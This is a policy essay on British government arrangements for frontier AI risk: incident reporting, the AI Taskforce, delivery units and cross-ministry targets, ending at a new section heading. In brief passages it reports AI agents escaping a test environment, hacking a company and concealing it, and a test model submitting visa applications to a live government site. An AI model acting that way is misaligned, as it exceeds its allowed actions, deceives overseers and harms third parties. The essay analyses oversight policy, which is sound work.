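# Turning agreement on frontier AI risk into action across government

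## What governments have agreed about frontier AI risk and what delivery means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build most of them, and the newest can write software, work through scientific problems and operate a computer for hours with little supervision. Frontier AI risk is the risk of severe harm from such models through misuse, failure or loss of human control. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for British MPs, gives cybercrime and engineered viruses as examples of misuse. It also describes a failure in the summer of 2026 that was partly a loss of control. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their testing environment, hacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps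 to conceal it. Researchers still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

Governments do most of their work through ministries, which are the main divisions of government, each with its own minister, budget and staff. Britain calls most of its ministries departments. The centre of government is the offices that serve the head of government and the cabinet and coordinate the ministries. In Britain these are 10 Downing Street and the Cabinet Office. Frontier AI risk fits badly into this arrangement. If an AI agent attacks a benefits system, the attack concerns the ministry that pays the benefits, the cyber defenders, the police and whichever officials deal with the company that built the model. They answer to different ministers, and all of them have other responsibilities.

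### The agreements so far

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British Prime Minister, hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the European Union. They accepted that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident, and promised to study the risks together and to develop policies at home. The declaration set no deadlines or legal duties. Some governments and leading developers also agreed at the summit that public bodies should test new models before release. That month Britain founded a testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, and ten other countries have similar organisations, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

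In 2024, within months of the testing agreement, a committee of MPs found that the Institute had been unable to examine some developers' models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee wanted the next government to identify any developer that had refused such access.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the main promises came from companies. Sixteen developers agreed to publish safety frameworks, state the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and hold back any model they could not keep below it. These Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own risk limit.

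Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and soon promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. On 30 November he proposed four guardrails to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set them out the same day. The first is control, which means that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The second is transparency, which asks developers to be open about the risks they know of and to report incidents quickly. The third is that independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham suggested that these experts might work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The fourth is that the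 public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors.

These are one government's proposals. Burnham hopes that the G20 will turn them into a "Manchester Compact" during the British presidency. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the chair. The leaders' summit that Britain will chair is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

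His warning drew on a four-page letter dated 29 November, which his office published on the day he spoke. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), told Burnham that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They called it highly uncertain how far this will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They believed, again with high uncertainty, that if nothing changes AI could outpace people's ability to supervise and control it, and that serious harm could follow. They were firmer that present safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

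A Reuters report in The Straits Times also attributes to the letter the remark that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript, those words are Burnham's own comment between two quotations. The passages he read aloud are more cautious than his comment.

### Three jobs that cross ministries

Officials have to carry out what leaders sign, and much of that work falls into three jobs. Incident response deals with AI incidents, in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Evaluation means testing frontier models to learn what they can do and how they fail. To do this, a government needs skilled staff, computing power, methods and access to the models. Compute governance covers the rules on the chips, data centres and cloud services that developers use to build and run AI. The table shows which British ministries each job involves.

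| Job | Ministries it needs |
|---|---|
| Incident response | The centre of government, for coordination; the foreign ministry, whose minister answers for the National Cyber Security Centre; the interior ministry, for the police and the domestic security service; the ministry whose service the incident has hit |
| Evaluation | The centre of government, for the AI Security Institute; the business and science ministry, for research funding and relations with developers; the defence and interior ministries, for secret knowledge of weapons and terrorism; the finance ministry, for the budget |
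| Compute governance | The business and science ministry, for export licences and industrial policy; the energy ministry, for electricity supply; the housing ministry, for planning permission; the foreign ministry, for agreements with allies on chip exports |

These ministries have different priorities. The business ministry has to attract AI companies as well as worry about the risks they pose, and an energy minister who is short of grid capacity may see a new data centre mainly as a large customer. Compute governance has also received the least attention from leaders. None of the four guardrails mentions chips or data centres. The closest measure in Burnham's announcement is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres under Britain's cyber security rules to protect their systems from attack, but leaves open who may use their computing power and for what.

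### A test of delivery

A government can announce a priority without doing much about it. A delivered priority is a commitment with five things: an owner, money, a measure, regular reviews and a consequence for failure. The owner is a named minister or official who answers for the commitment and can spend the money on it. The measure is a figure or date that lets an outsider tell whether the commitment has been met. Someone with authority reviews progress against that measure, and someone faces a consequence if the commitment is missed.

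The part of the transparency guardrail under which developers should report incidents quickly makes a good trial, because other governments, and Britain itself in a related field, have already gone further. Research on reporting systems also suggests that the five-part test covers roughly the right things. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries, sorts the design choices under seven headings, including who receives the reports, which incidents count, how authorities enforce reporting and what happens after a report. Money is the only part of the test without its own heading.

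Burnham's announcement named no official or body to receive the reports. The AI Security Institute could do so, as could the National Cyber Security Centre, which already receives reports of cyberattacks. The government has also said that it will launch an "agentic AI incident response capability", but Rough describes this as a response to the summer's incidents, which is a different task from running a reporting scheme. The United States was quicker to assign responsibility. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for laboratories to flag incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

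The government has committed money to related work. The last Spending Review provided £200 million, and the Budget has since added £500 million, to be shared between tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office announced these sums but gave no figure for collecting or investigating reports of AI incidents, so this part of the test is at best half met.

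The guardrail has no measure. Its text says "quick", and Burnham said "rapidly" in front of the MPs, but neither word sets a number of hours, and there is no definition of an incident. A recent American case shows some of what this leaves open. Anthropic disclosed in October that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website in May and August. The company itself reported the episode to the government, as companies are meant to under the guardrail. Whether the report was quick depends on when Anthropic found out and on a time limit that the guardrail does not contain.

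The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does set deadlines. Companies that sign it must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). But a deadline only helps if the incident meets the definition of what must be reported. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the EU's AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

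The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that break the rules. An AI agent that escaped its controls inside a developer's laboratory would probably not trigger this duty unless it attacked one of the services the Bill covers. The Bill does not currently cover the government's own services, and ministers have promised only to review whether to include them, even after November's cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

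The dates Burnham has given are for diplomatic meetings, first in Miami and then at the leaders' summit in November 2027. Governments can use those meetings to review how the negotiation is going, but his announcement set no date for checking whether developers are reporting.

The consequence is the weakest part, and the gap is an old one. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, earlier called the lack of incident reporting a concerning gap in the UK's regulatory plans. On 4 September 2026 the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister what reporting requirements existed and whether they were adequate, in a letter published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, including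 the absence of mandatory incident reporting and the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but the government had introduced no such legislation by mid-October 2026, when Rough was writing. The AI Security Institute cannot fill this gap, because it has no legal power to make companies share their models and does not want to be a regulator. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not wish to mandate requirements for developers. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told MPs in September that the government was still considering the full range of possible interventions.

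Holding a proposal to this standard within days of its announcement may seem harsh, particularly when Burnham called it the start of a conversation. Beginning abroad is also reasonable, because firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concedes, and a shared G20 rule would bind more of them than a British one. But the 24-hour rule for cyberattacks shows that British ministers can write a measure and a penalty when they want to, and they could name an owner for incident reports now while the diplomacy continues.

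### Who is in charge in Britain

If an owner emerges, it will come from a structure that is only a few months old. On 24 July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. Its chair, Lord Vallance, was formerly the government's chief scientific adviser and reports directly to Burnham. The Taskforce reports to the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, and to Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, who also leads it. Narayan attends Cabinet, and his post spans the Cabinet Office and the business and science ministry.

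The Taskforce sits in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, alongside 10 Downing Street and the core functions of the Cabinet Office, under the First Secretary of State, Louise Haigh. The July plan also moved responsibility for the AI Security Institute to this office from the science and technology ministry, so the people who test frontier models are now in the same part of government as those who run AI strategy. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that Leung would also be the Taskforce's security adviser, which links the two groups directly.

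The Taskforce's published remit is first to "transform public services and unlock growth and prosperity across the country", and it also leads on AI adoption across the public sector. Security appears in the July announcement mainly in a remark by Narayan and in the sentence about moving the Institute. The government cited the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce as its model, an empowered unit with clear accountability to the Prime Minister. Unlike that unit, which had only one job, this one has several. Because its remit begins with growth, officials with limited time have good reason to work on growth.

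The third and newest piece is an AI Cabinet Committee, which Burnham announced on 30 November. He will chair it, and its purpose is to pursue the opportunities of AI "while managing it safely". A committee of ministers under the Prime Minister can settle a dispute between the business and interior ministries in a way that a taskforce chair cannot. The announcement did not include the committee's membership or how often it would meet.

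## The case for a delivery unit at the centre of government

A cabinet committee can settle a dispute between ministers, but somebody still has to check whether the ministries did what their ministers agreed. Supporters of delivery units think governments neglect this work more than any other. A delivery unit is a small team at the centre of government that tracks a few priorities and helps ministries meet them, without running the services itself. Tony Blair created the first one in 2001 as British Prime Minister and put Michael Barber, a former education adviser, in charge. Both men have argued for the idea since, and several governments have copied it.

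### Blair's first term

Blair presents the unit as a way to correct his own mistake. In the World Bank's *Delivering Results* (2013), the transcript of a public conversation with Barber, he recalled that he had at first believed the civil service would change if he pushed it hard enough. About two years after taking office, he complained to senior officials that nothing was happening. One replied that the British civil service had never been about delivering results and that its job was to give advice.

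The government already had targets by then. In 1998 the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, introduced Public Service Agreements, which set out what each ministry should achieve with its money. The Institute for Government (2014), a think tank, found that the first agreements had little effect. They contained some 600 targets, and the Treasury had fixed the budgets before announcing them, so it had nothing left to bargain with. Nobody knew which officials would be held accountable for failures.

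Barber had run a unit in the education ministry that helped to raise literacy in primary schools. *Unlocking Social and Economic Growth*, a Harvard teaching case (Andrade and Atun, 2016), describes this as one of the few demonstrable successes of Blair's first term. Shortly before the June 2001 election, Barber drafted a plan to do the same for the whole government. The new unit would stick to a small number of the Prime Minister's priorities, and he would commit his own time to them in fixed meetings. Blair won the election and asked Barber to start within days.

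### How the method worked

Barber took Blair a list of about 20 subjects, and Blair told him to cut it to four areas, which became health, education, transport, and crime and asylum. Within these, the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit worked on 17 of the roughly 120 priority agreements that the Treasury then had with ministries. Using the Treasury's targets calmed its fear that the unit would be a rival. It also meant that the ministries had already accepted the goals and had money for them. Each priority needed a numerical target and a deadline. For example, by the end of 2004, no patient was to spend more than four hours in a hospital emergency department.

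The unit then asked the ministries for delivery plans. Barber thought the first batch ranged "from the barely adequate to the absolutely dreadful". Many were thoughtful essays about aims, but none gave enough detail on the delivery chain (the people and organisations through which a minister's decision reaches a ward or a classroom), and few explained what data the ministry would collect.

Barber most wanted a plan to include a trajectory, the expected path of the measure over time, with a figure for each date between now and the target. The U.S. Education Delivery Institute's *Deliverology 101* (2009), a manual with a preface by Barber, explains how to draw one. Officials estimate where the measure would go if they changed nothing, then add the effect they expect from each planned step at the time they expect it. They check the result against what similar places have achieved. The estimates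 are often crude, according to the manual, but they are useful because officials commit in advance to how much each step should achieve, so they can spot a shortfall within months and trace it to the assumption that was wrong.

Blair received progress reports on a fixed schedule, with a monthly note on each of the four ministries, so about one a week. Every two or three months he also held a stocktake for each ministry, a meeting of one to three hours to review its progress with the minister, its most senior official, the Treasury and Barber. Each stocktake opened with a short presentation of figures that everyone had accepted beforehand, which left less room to argue about the data. At one health stocktake Blair told Alan Milburn, the health secretary, that a target seemed to have stalled and asked what he was going to do about it.

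Twice a year the unit rated every priority green, amber-green, amber-red or red to forecast whether the ministry would meet the goal. Staff combined the latest figures with their judgement of how hard the goal was, how good the planning was, how much capacity the ministry had and how far the work had got. A capable official could therefore get a red for reasons outside his or her control. Barber chose four grades because a scale with a midpoint would have let people avoid deciding. Ministries could challenge a rating with evidence but seldom did. The unit kept the ratings confidential so that people would speak frankly. In a sample ranking from July 2004, only three of the 21 priorities were green and four were red.

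When a goal was in trouble, the unit could carry out a priority review. Five or six people from the unit and the ministry spent about a month visiting a place that was doing well and one that was doing badly, asking the same questions in both. They then wrote a short list of actions. Andrade and Atun describe a review of emergency departments in 2002, when about 80 per cent of patients were getting through within four hours. At a department that was doing badly, the reviewers found that managers kept patients waiting on purpose to strengthen their case for more money. At one that was doing well, staff treated minor injuries as soon as people arrived. The ministry spread that practice, and the figure reached 90 per cent in March 2003.

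Progress then stalled. At a stocktake later that year, Blair asked what reward a hospital got for meeting the target, and nobody answered because there was none. By December the ministry had designed a system of payments, and progress resumed, although critics have disputed how much of the improvement was real.

The unit never had more than about 40 staff, plus a £2 million budget for consultants, but the Institute for Government reports that Blair sometimes spent as much as half a day a week on its work. Meetings explain only part of that time, since three-hour stocktakes with each of four ministries every two months come to about an hour and a half a week. The rest was presumably preparation and reading, or else the half-day describes only the busiest weeks.

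### A worked example

Suppose the British government set a measurable goal for the part of its transparency guardrail that covers incidents. Within a year, ministries would be assessing 90 per cent of AI incident reports within three days. The figures in this example are invented.

Officials start at 40 per cent and expect to stay there if they change nothing. They think a common form will add 10 points by April, a night rota 15 by July, a shared case file 15 by October and extra staff 10 by the following January. Adding these gains to the starting 40 per cent gives the trajectory.

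| Review | Planned share assessed in three days | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Start, January | 40% | 40% |
| First, April | 50% | 52% |
| Second, July | 65% | 56% |
| Third, October | 80% | |
| Fourth, January | 90% | |

In July the ministries are nine points behind. The unit checks the data, then divides the quarter's 200 reports by how many ministries each concerned. Officials met the deadline for 96 of the 120 reports that concerned a single ministry (80 per cent), but for 16 of the 80 that concerned two or more (20 per cent). The night rota therefore seems to work, and the problem seems to be with reports that ministries have to handle together.

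The unit rates the goal amber-red and sets up a priority review. Two of its staff and three officials from the ministries follow 20 late reports from arrival to decision. Most of the reports sat for four days before any ministry agreed to take the lead. The team recommends that a duty officer name a lead ministry within 12 hours and that the choice stand unless a minister overturns it. No ministry can impose this rule on the others, so the unit takes it to the stocktake, where the Prime Minister gets the ministers to accept it, name the officer and set a starting date.

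The split figures also show how hard the October milestone has become. If another 200 reports arrive, officials must assess 160 of them in time to meet it. If they again manage 96 single-ministry reports, they would need to assess 64 of the 80 shared ones, four times as many as in July. A more realistic forecast is 108 single-ministry reports and 40 shared ones, a total of 148, or 74 per cent. The unit would give the Prime Minister this forecast, leave the January target unchanged, and press the ministries for further steps to close the gap.

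Something similar happened in Los Angeles, where Mayor Antonio Villaraigosa had a delivery unit modelled on Britain's. He had promised to synchronise all 4,385 of the city's traffic signals, but the work fell behind because the transport department could not get permission to hire engineers. The mayor's unit brought the transport, administrative and personnel offices together and got the hiring approved, the U.S. Education Delivery Institute reports.

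### Why the leader's time is supposed to matter

Advocates of the method think a leader's attention is scarce, officials notice where it goes, and it usually goes to the latest crisis. Clement (2022), in *The Art of Delivery*, a history of the unit on the government's website, calls the Prime Minister's time the most valued resource in Whitehall, the British civil service. A stocktake commits some of that time in advance. A ministry that knows its minister must explain a figure to the Prime Minister in ten weeks has a reason to work on it now. In the World Bank conversation, Barber stressed that it matters more for the time to be regular than long. On 11 September 2001, two months into the job, he passed Blair's office, saw it full of military and airline advisers, and decided that his task was to carry on with domestic work.

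Claire O'Connor, who ran the Los Angeles unit, said that before every review with the mayor, people signed papers, returned calls and went over their data because nobody wanted to look bad in front of him. She added that the hard part was keeping this up afterwards.

Britain's experience gives some support to the case for a delivery unit. Ministries lost no money if they missed a target, so the pressure was almost entirely personal, yet one former head of a ministry told the Institute for Government that he saw the priority agreements "as defining my job". The Treasury was supposed to monitor the other agreements, but officials regarded this as window dressing. The comparison is imperfect because Barber had picked goals that were easy to measure in fields his staff knew. The unit also sometimes found it harder to get ministries to act in 2003 and 2004, when the Iraq war and a rivalry with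 Gordon Brown, the Chancellor, were taking up Blair's time. Clement, who has worked through Barber's diaries, doubts the common view that Blair lost interest in domestic policy. She told Brecknell (2025), in *Delivery driver*, that it "didn't quite feel right", given how much of the programme went ahead.

The diaries also suggest that the form of the meeting matters. At the start of Blair's third term, the stocktake became more like a cabinet committee, with Brown in the room, and he and Blair argued about philosophy instead of reviewing the priorities. Burnham's AI Cabinet Committee could have the same problem unless it has a short list of goals and agreed figures to discuss.

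Barber says the unit achieved about 80 per cent of its goals, but a table from his own book, which Andrade and Atun reproduce in simplified form, shows a weaker record. By 2005, 24 of its 26 priorities had improved since 2001. But 18 of them had targets, and of those the government had hit or was on course for ten, had missed five, and could not yet tell about three. Improvement in 24 priorities is still impressive, although public spending was also rising quickly.

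Other leaders found the record persuasive. In *The origins and practice of delivery* (2013), Barber singles out Dalton McGuinty in Ontario, Najib Razak in Malaysia and Shahbaz Sharif in the Pakistani province of Punjab. Sharif's government collected data from 60,000 schools every month, and Barber, who was advising it, reported well over a million extra children in school within about a year. Rentoul, in *The whole point of setting a target is to distort activity* (2016), reports that Justin Trudeau told Barber he wanted a unit in his first term in Canada, when many leaders wait for their second. Barber argues that the copies that failed adopted the form of a delivery unit without its discipline. That may be true, but it is hard to disprove, since an advocate can blame almost any failure on half-hearted copying.

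### Tracking the work and doing it

A delivery unit differs from a taskforce, which is a temporary body with its own staff, and often its own budget, that does the work itself, such as Britain's Vaccine Taskforce of 2020. McKinsey's *Deliverology*, which Barber co-wrote, says that a delivery unit should not manage the organisations it is trying to influence or be managed by them. It relies on the leader's authority instead. Ministries working with Barber's unit kept responsibility for their targets and got the credit for meeting them, which made the unit easier for ministers to accept. The unit also had no programme of its own to defend when it judged their progress.

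The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce lacks that distance because it leads on AI adoption itself. Under Barber's rule, somebody outside the Taskforce would rate its progress.

### What the argument takes for granted

The method depends on the leader taking part. Blair's officials prepared for stocktakes because they expected him to attend, and a delivery unit has little authority if the leader does not read its reports.

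A delivery unit also needs a measurable goal that the government can affect. Barber said in 2016 that David Cameron's target for net migration was a poor one because it depended on things outside the government's control. Even a good measure may lack data, and in some areas the Delivery Unit waited two or three years for ministries to improve their data systems. It is fairly easy to count how many incident reports officials assess on time, but much harder to measure whether people can still control a frontier model, and much of what affects this happens inside private companies.

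Finally, ministries must be able to act once someone has found the obstacle. Adrian Brown, who worked in the unit from 2002, says in *Special delivery* (Dunton, 2024) that the approach suits systems that already function and need to become better, faster and cheaper. In his time it also benefited from fast-growing budgets and fairly competent ministries. Blair later found the opposite while advising a government that wanted to reduce deaths among mothers and young children. International donors had the money ready, but nobody in the health ministry could run the programme. He concluded that the government would have to bring in new people before tracking results could help.

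## The case for targets that several ministries share

Barber's unit reviewed one ministry at a time, and a delivery unit relies on the Prime Minister to clear delays between ministries. Cross-cutting targets are measurable goals that need the work of more than one ministry. Their supporters think these delays will keep happening as long as each minister and senior official answers only for one ministry's part, so they want several ministries to answer for the result itself.

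### Why problems fall between ministries

Officials in New Zealand have made this argument most fully, since few governments had divided themselves up so thoroughly. In the late 1980s the country split its public service into many small agencies, most with a single purpose. Each agency's chief executive had wide freedom over staff and money, and in return was accountable for the goods and services the agency produced. Agencies became more efficient at their own work. But the Secretariat for State Sector Reform's *Better Public Services* (2011), a draft paper by officials supporting a government review, found that the strongest incentives were vertical. Agencies could work together, but budgets, reporting rules and appraisals gave them little reason to, and cooperation often depended on a chief executive's personal commitment. Ministers also tended to defend their own policies and ministries.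 Some problems had no owner, while others, such as youth unemployment, had several, none of whom controlled every step towards a solution.

Scott and Boyd's *Interagency Performance Targets* (2017) gives the example of long-term unemployment. In 2012 about 78,000 New Zealanders had been on jobseeker benefits for over a year, and the Ministry of Social Development was trying largely alone to get them into work. Many were ill or lacked training, problems that were the responsibility of the health and education ministries. Ordinary targets can make such a problem worse, because officials who help another ministry seldom improve their own ministry's figures.

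The same could happen with frontier AI. Suppose the AI Security Institute finds that a new model helps attackers break into hospital systems. The Institute's job is done once it reports the finding, the business ministry's once it has spoken to the developer, and the health ministry's once it has warned hospitals. All three can show they did their part, but the hospitals may still be exposed.

Committees alone did not solve the problem in New Zealand. From 2001 the government asked agencies to form groups and describe their joint effect on society, but the outcomes changed so slowly that nobody could tell whether the groups were helping, and interest faded after 2004. Ministers judged the clusters of agencies that followed, known as sectors, by signs of cooperation, so the sectors with the best reputations had the most active governance groups, the most subcommittees and the most joint statements.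 Some became more interested in working together than in achieving anything for the public. Burnham's AI Cabinet Committee could end up the same way if ministers judge it by its meetings.

### Three ways to share a goal

Britain made the largest attempt at shared targets. In October 2007 the UK Government (2007) announced 30 Public Service Agreements, all shared by several ministries, whereas most earlier agreements had belonged to one. A Secretary of State, the minister in charge of a ministry, led each agreement. A cabinet committee monitored progress, held ministries to account and settled disputes between them. A senior official chaired a board of officials from every ministry involved and reported to the committee.

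Ministries tracked the 30 priorities through 152 indicators, according to *Taking the Measure of Government Performance* (2010), a review by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. (Dunton gives 153, probably because one indicator had two sets of data.) Only 40 indicators had a specific target, meaning a level to reach by a set date. The Treasury had told ministries to set a target only if they were confident it was the best way to improve performance. For the other indicators, the government expected an improvement on the past trend.

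HM Treasury's *PSA Delivery Agreement 16* (2007) made seven ministries accountable for getting more socially excluded adults into settled housing and into work, education or training. It covered people leaving care, offenders on probation, people using specialist mental health services and people with learning disabilities. The Cabinet Office's minister took the lead, and local councils led the work on the ground. The agreement set no compulsory national targets, and the Treasury called it a commitment to "a direction of travel". Four of its eight indicators had no starting figure yet, and the government did not expect one until autumn 2008 or 2009.

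Another agreement aimed to reduce the risk from international terrorism, but the government did not publish how it would measure success. Blick accepted in *Public Service Agreements* that the subject was sensitive, but objected that withholding all the measures helped neither democracy nor public confidence. A shared target for frontier AI could raise the same difficulty, since some evaluations deal with weapons and others with models that companies have not released.

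In 2012, with budgets frozen after the global financial crisis, New Zealand's cabinet narrowed its focus to ten problems that had resisted earlier efforts. It set a result, a five-year target and a measure for each, with advice from the national statistics office. For example, agencies had to cut the number of people who had been on jobseeker benefits for over a year from 78,000 to 55,000, and raise the share of common government transactions completed online from 24 to 70 per cent. Each result had a lead minister and a lead chief executive. Some results were closely related, so five ministers and five chief executives covered all ten.

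Every six months the New Zealand government published a graph of each measure, a rating from green to red and a short account of recent work. Unlike Barber's ratings, these were public, but chief executives proposed the ratings for their own work and ministers then confirmed or changed them. Scott and Boyd concede that the public could not see how the ratings were decided, which made the graphs more useful to outsiders than the ratings.

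New Zealand twice changed how it held its chief executives to account. The State Services Commissioner, who employs them, at first planned to appraise each lead chief executive on the whole group's performance, but this left the others feeling less committed. By 2014 the Commissioner was appraising every chief executive in a group on their own contribution. But the Commissioner's staff knew much less than the agencies did about who had done what, so they had to judge how cooperatively people behaved, and chief executives felt that this undervalued their work. By 2016 the chief executives in a group were appraised together on the group's result, and their bonuses depended on it.

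A 2010 US law requires the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, to work with federal agencies to set a limited number of cross-agency priority goals at least every four years. The goals cover both public policy, such as cybersecurity, and the running of government, such as procurement. The director of OMB reviews progress every quarter, and OMB publishes updates on Performance.gov.

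Each goal also has more than one leader. *Government Performance Management* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes guidance under which at least two people share accountability for a goal, with leaders from both the president's staff and the main agencies. A 2024 law requires at least two officials to be jointly responsible for each goal.

The American goals are broader than New Zealand's. John Kamensky, a fellow at the research centre that published Scott and Boyd's study, writes in an accompanying note that the 2014 goals typically had no distinct outcome target. The cybersecurity goal covered three initiatives, each with its own strategy.

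| | Britain, from 2007 | New Zealand, 2012 to 2017 | United States, since 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of goals | 30, with 152 indicators | 10 | 15 in 2014, later 16 |
| Who is accountable | A lead Secretary of State, who answers to a cabinet committee, and a senior official with a board from all the ministries involved | A lead minister and, at first, a lead chief executive; later all the chief executives in the group | At least two leaders, from the president's staff and the main agencies |
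| Money attached | Agreed alongside three-year budgets, but with no fixed link between the two | No general increase; after a legal change in 2013, agencies could pool funds more easily | No budget for each goal; since 2016 agencies may transfer up to $15 million to support coordination |
| Publication | Agreements and progress reports, but not the measures for terrorism | Graphs and ratings every six months | Quarterly updates |
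| Sanction | No fixed penalty; questions from the cabinet committee | Appraisals and bonuses of chief executives | No fixed penalty; questions from the director of OMB |

New Zealand's scheme comes closest to meeting the five-part test of a delivered priority. It had named owners, numerical targets with deadlines, regular public reviews and a personal consequence for senior officials, but little funding. Britain named many owners, but most of its indicators had no target level. The American goals are reviewed most often, but a leader who reports some progress on a broad goal can hardly fail.

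### Why a few public goals create commitment

Scott and Boyd report progress on all ten of New Zealand's results, but they think coordinating several agencies took about as much time and effort as before. In earlier schemes officials had stopped when they ran into these obstacles, but this time they kept going. Psychologists call this goal commitment, the determination to pursue a goal when it becomes difficult. Scott and Boyd's argument is mainly about how a government can create it among people who work for different bosses.

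A government with hundreds of targets can miss one without much embarrassment, but if it has only ten, each failure is conspicuous. Long discussions with the agencies before the cabinet chose the ten targets also helped, because people feel more bound by a target they had a say in, and the agencies know what is achievable. The Secretariat for State Sector Reform had warned in 2011 that British targets suffered when ministers involved public servants too little in choosing the measures.

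Publishing the goals gave officials a reason to take them seriously. New Zealand's public servants had seen many programmes begin with an announcement and quietly disappear, so it was sensible to wait for the next one to do the same. Once ministers had announced a figure and promised a report every six months, opponents and journalists could remind them of it, which made the programme politically harder to drop. The government was also lucky that, well before the 2014 election, it became clear the governing party would probably win. Officials could therefore expect the programme to last long enough for someone to ask them about the results.

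The goals also had to be specific, as the ninth result showed. The cabinet wanted a one-stop online shop for businesses, set a target of cutting the cost of dealing with government by 25 per cent, and measured progress by surveying businesses on how much effort those dealings took. Officials spent time debating whether they were responsible for the shop, the target or the survey result, and progress was slow at first. People took up clearer goals as their own. Public servants across the country talked about "reaching 85 percent", the share of 18-year-olds who were to finish school with a qualification. Scott and Boyd attributed this more to a sense of duty to the public than to fear of a bad appraisal.

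They also found that the most successful groups left the main decisions to two or three agencies and brought in others when needed, because people feel less responsible as a group grows. This may not be a firm rule, since eight agencies worked on moving services online and that target was on course.

People stay committed longer when they can see that their work is having an effect. New Zealand therefore measured intermediate outcomes, which lie between what an agency produces and the final benefit to society. For immunisation, the target was the share of children who had received their vaccinations, a step between promoting vaccines and reducing disease. That share matters in itself and can change within months. For frontier AI, an equivalent might be the share of serious flaws found in the AI Security Institute's tests that are fixed within three months. A target for the number of tests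 would reward the Institute for activity alone, and officials would learn nothing in the meantime if they waited to see whether a catastrophe happened.

Boyd worked for the commission that appraised the chief executives, and both he and Scott were helping the government assess the programme's progress. They argue that extra attention alone cannot explain the improvements, because these problems had persisted despite plenty of earlier attention. But that attention had not come with a deadline and a public graph, so the comparison does not show how much sharing responsibility added.

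### What the argument takes for granted

Supporters of shared targets assume that a government can hold officials to account for results they only partly control. Under New Zealand's final arrangement, a chief executive could lose a bonus because another agency had failed, or earn one through other people's work. Scott and Boyd call this "undoubtedly unfair" but defend it because it seems to produce the best results. Officials who cannot escape blame by saying they did their own part have a reason to help the others. A fairer system would require knowing what each person contributed, and the Commissioner's attempt in 2014 showed how hard that is.

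The defence is convincing for two or three chief executives who can see what the others are doing and have only a bonus at stake. It is less convincing for the seven ministries that shared the British agreement on excluded adults, because any one of them could reasonably think its own effort would make little difference to the result.

A result may also depend largely on people and events outside government. The National Audit Office gave examples from the British indicators. Ministers had a clear influence on whether builders met the milestones for the London Olympics. They were one influence among several on whether offenders found jobs, and it was uncertain how far they affected the world's carbon emissions up to 2050. Goals for frontier AI vary in the same way. British ministries can decide between themselves how quickly to name a lead for an incident. They can influence how many new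 models the AI Security Institute tests before release, but developers have to agree to the tests. They have little influence over whether a model built abroad escapes human control, so a penalty for failing to prevent it would mostly punish them for bad luck.

Officials also need their ministers to agree. New Zealand's chief executives still answered to their own ministers, whose conflicting priorities had limited what agencies could promise one another. The most successful groups had a dedicated set of ministers who settled these conflicts together. Britain's AI Cabinet Committee could settle such conflicts over AI if its members include the ministers whose priorities clash.

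Finally, the approach works best among people who already trust each other. Scott and Boyd saw better progress where agencies had succeeded together on smaller projects, and they treat this as one reason to choose one problem over another. The ministries involved in Britain's new AI arrangements may have little of this history. New Zealand's newer groups did better when they started with simple tasks, such as sharing information.

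## The case for one body with its own money and legal powers

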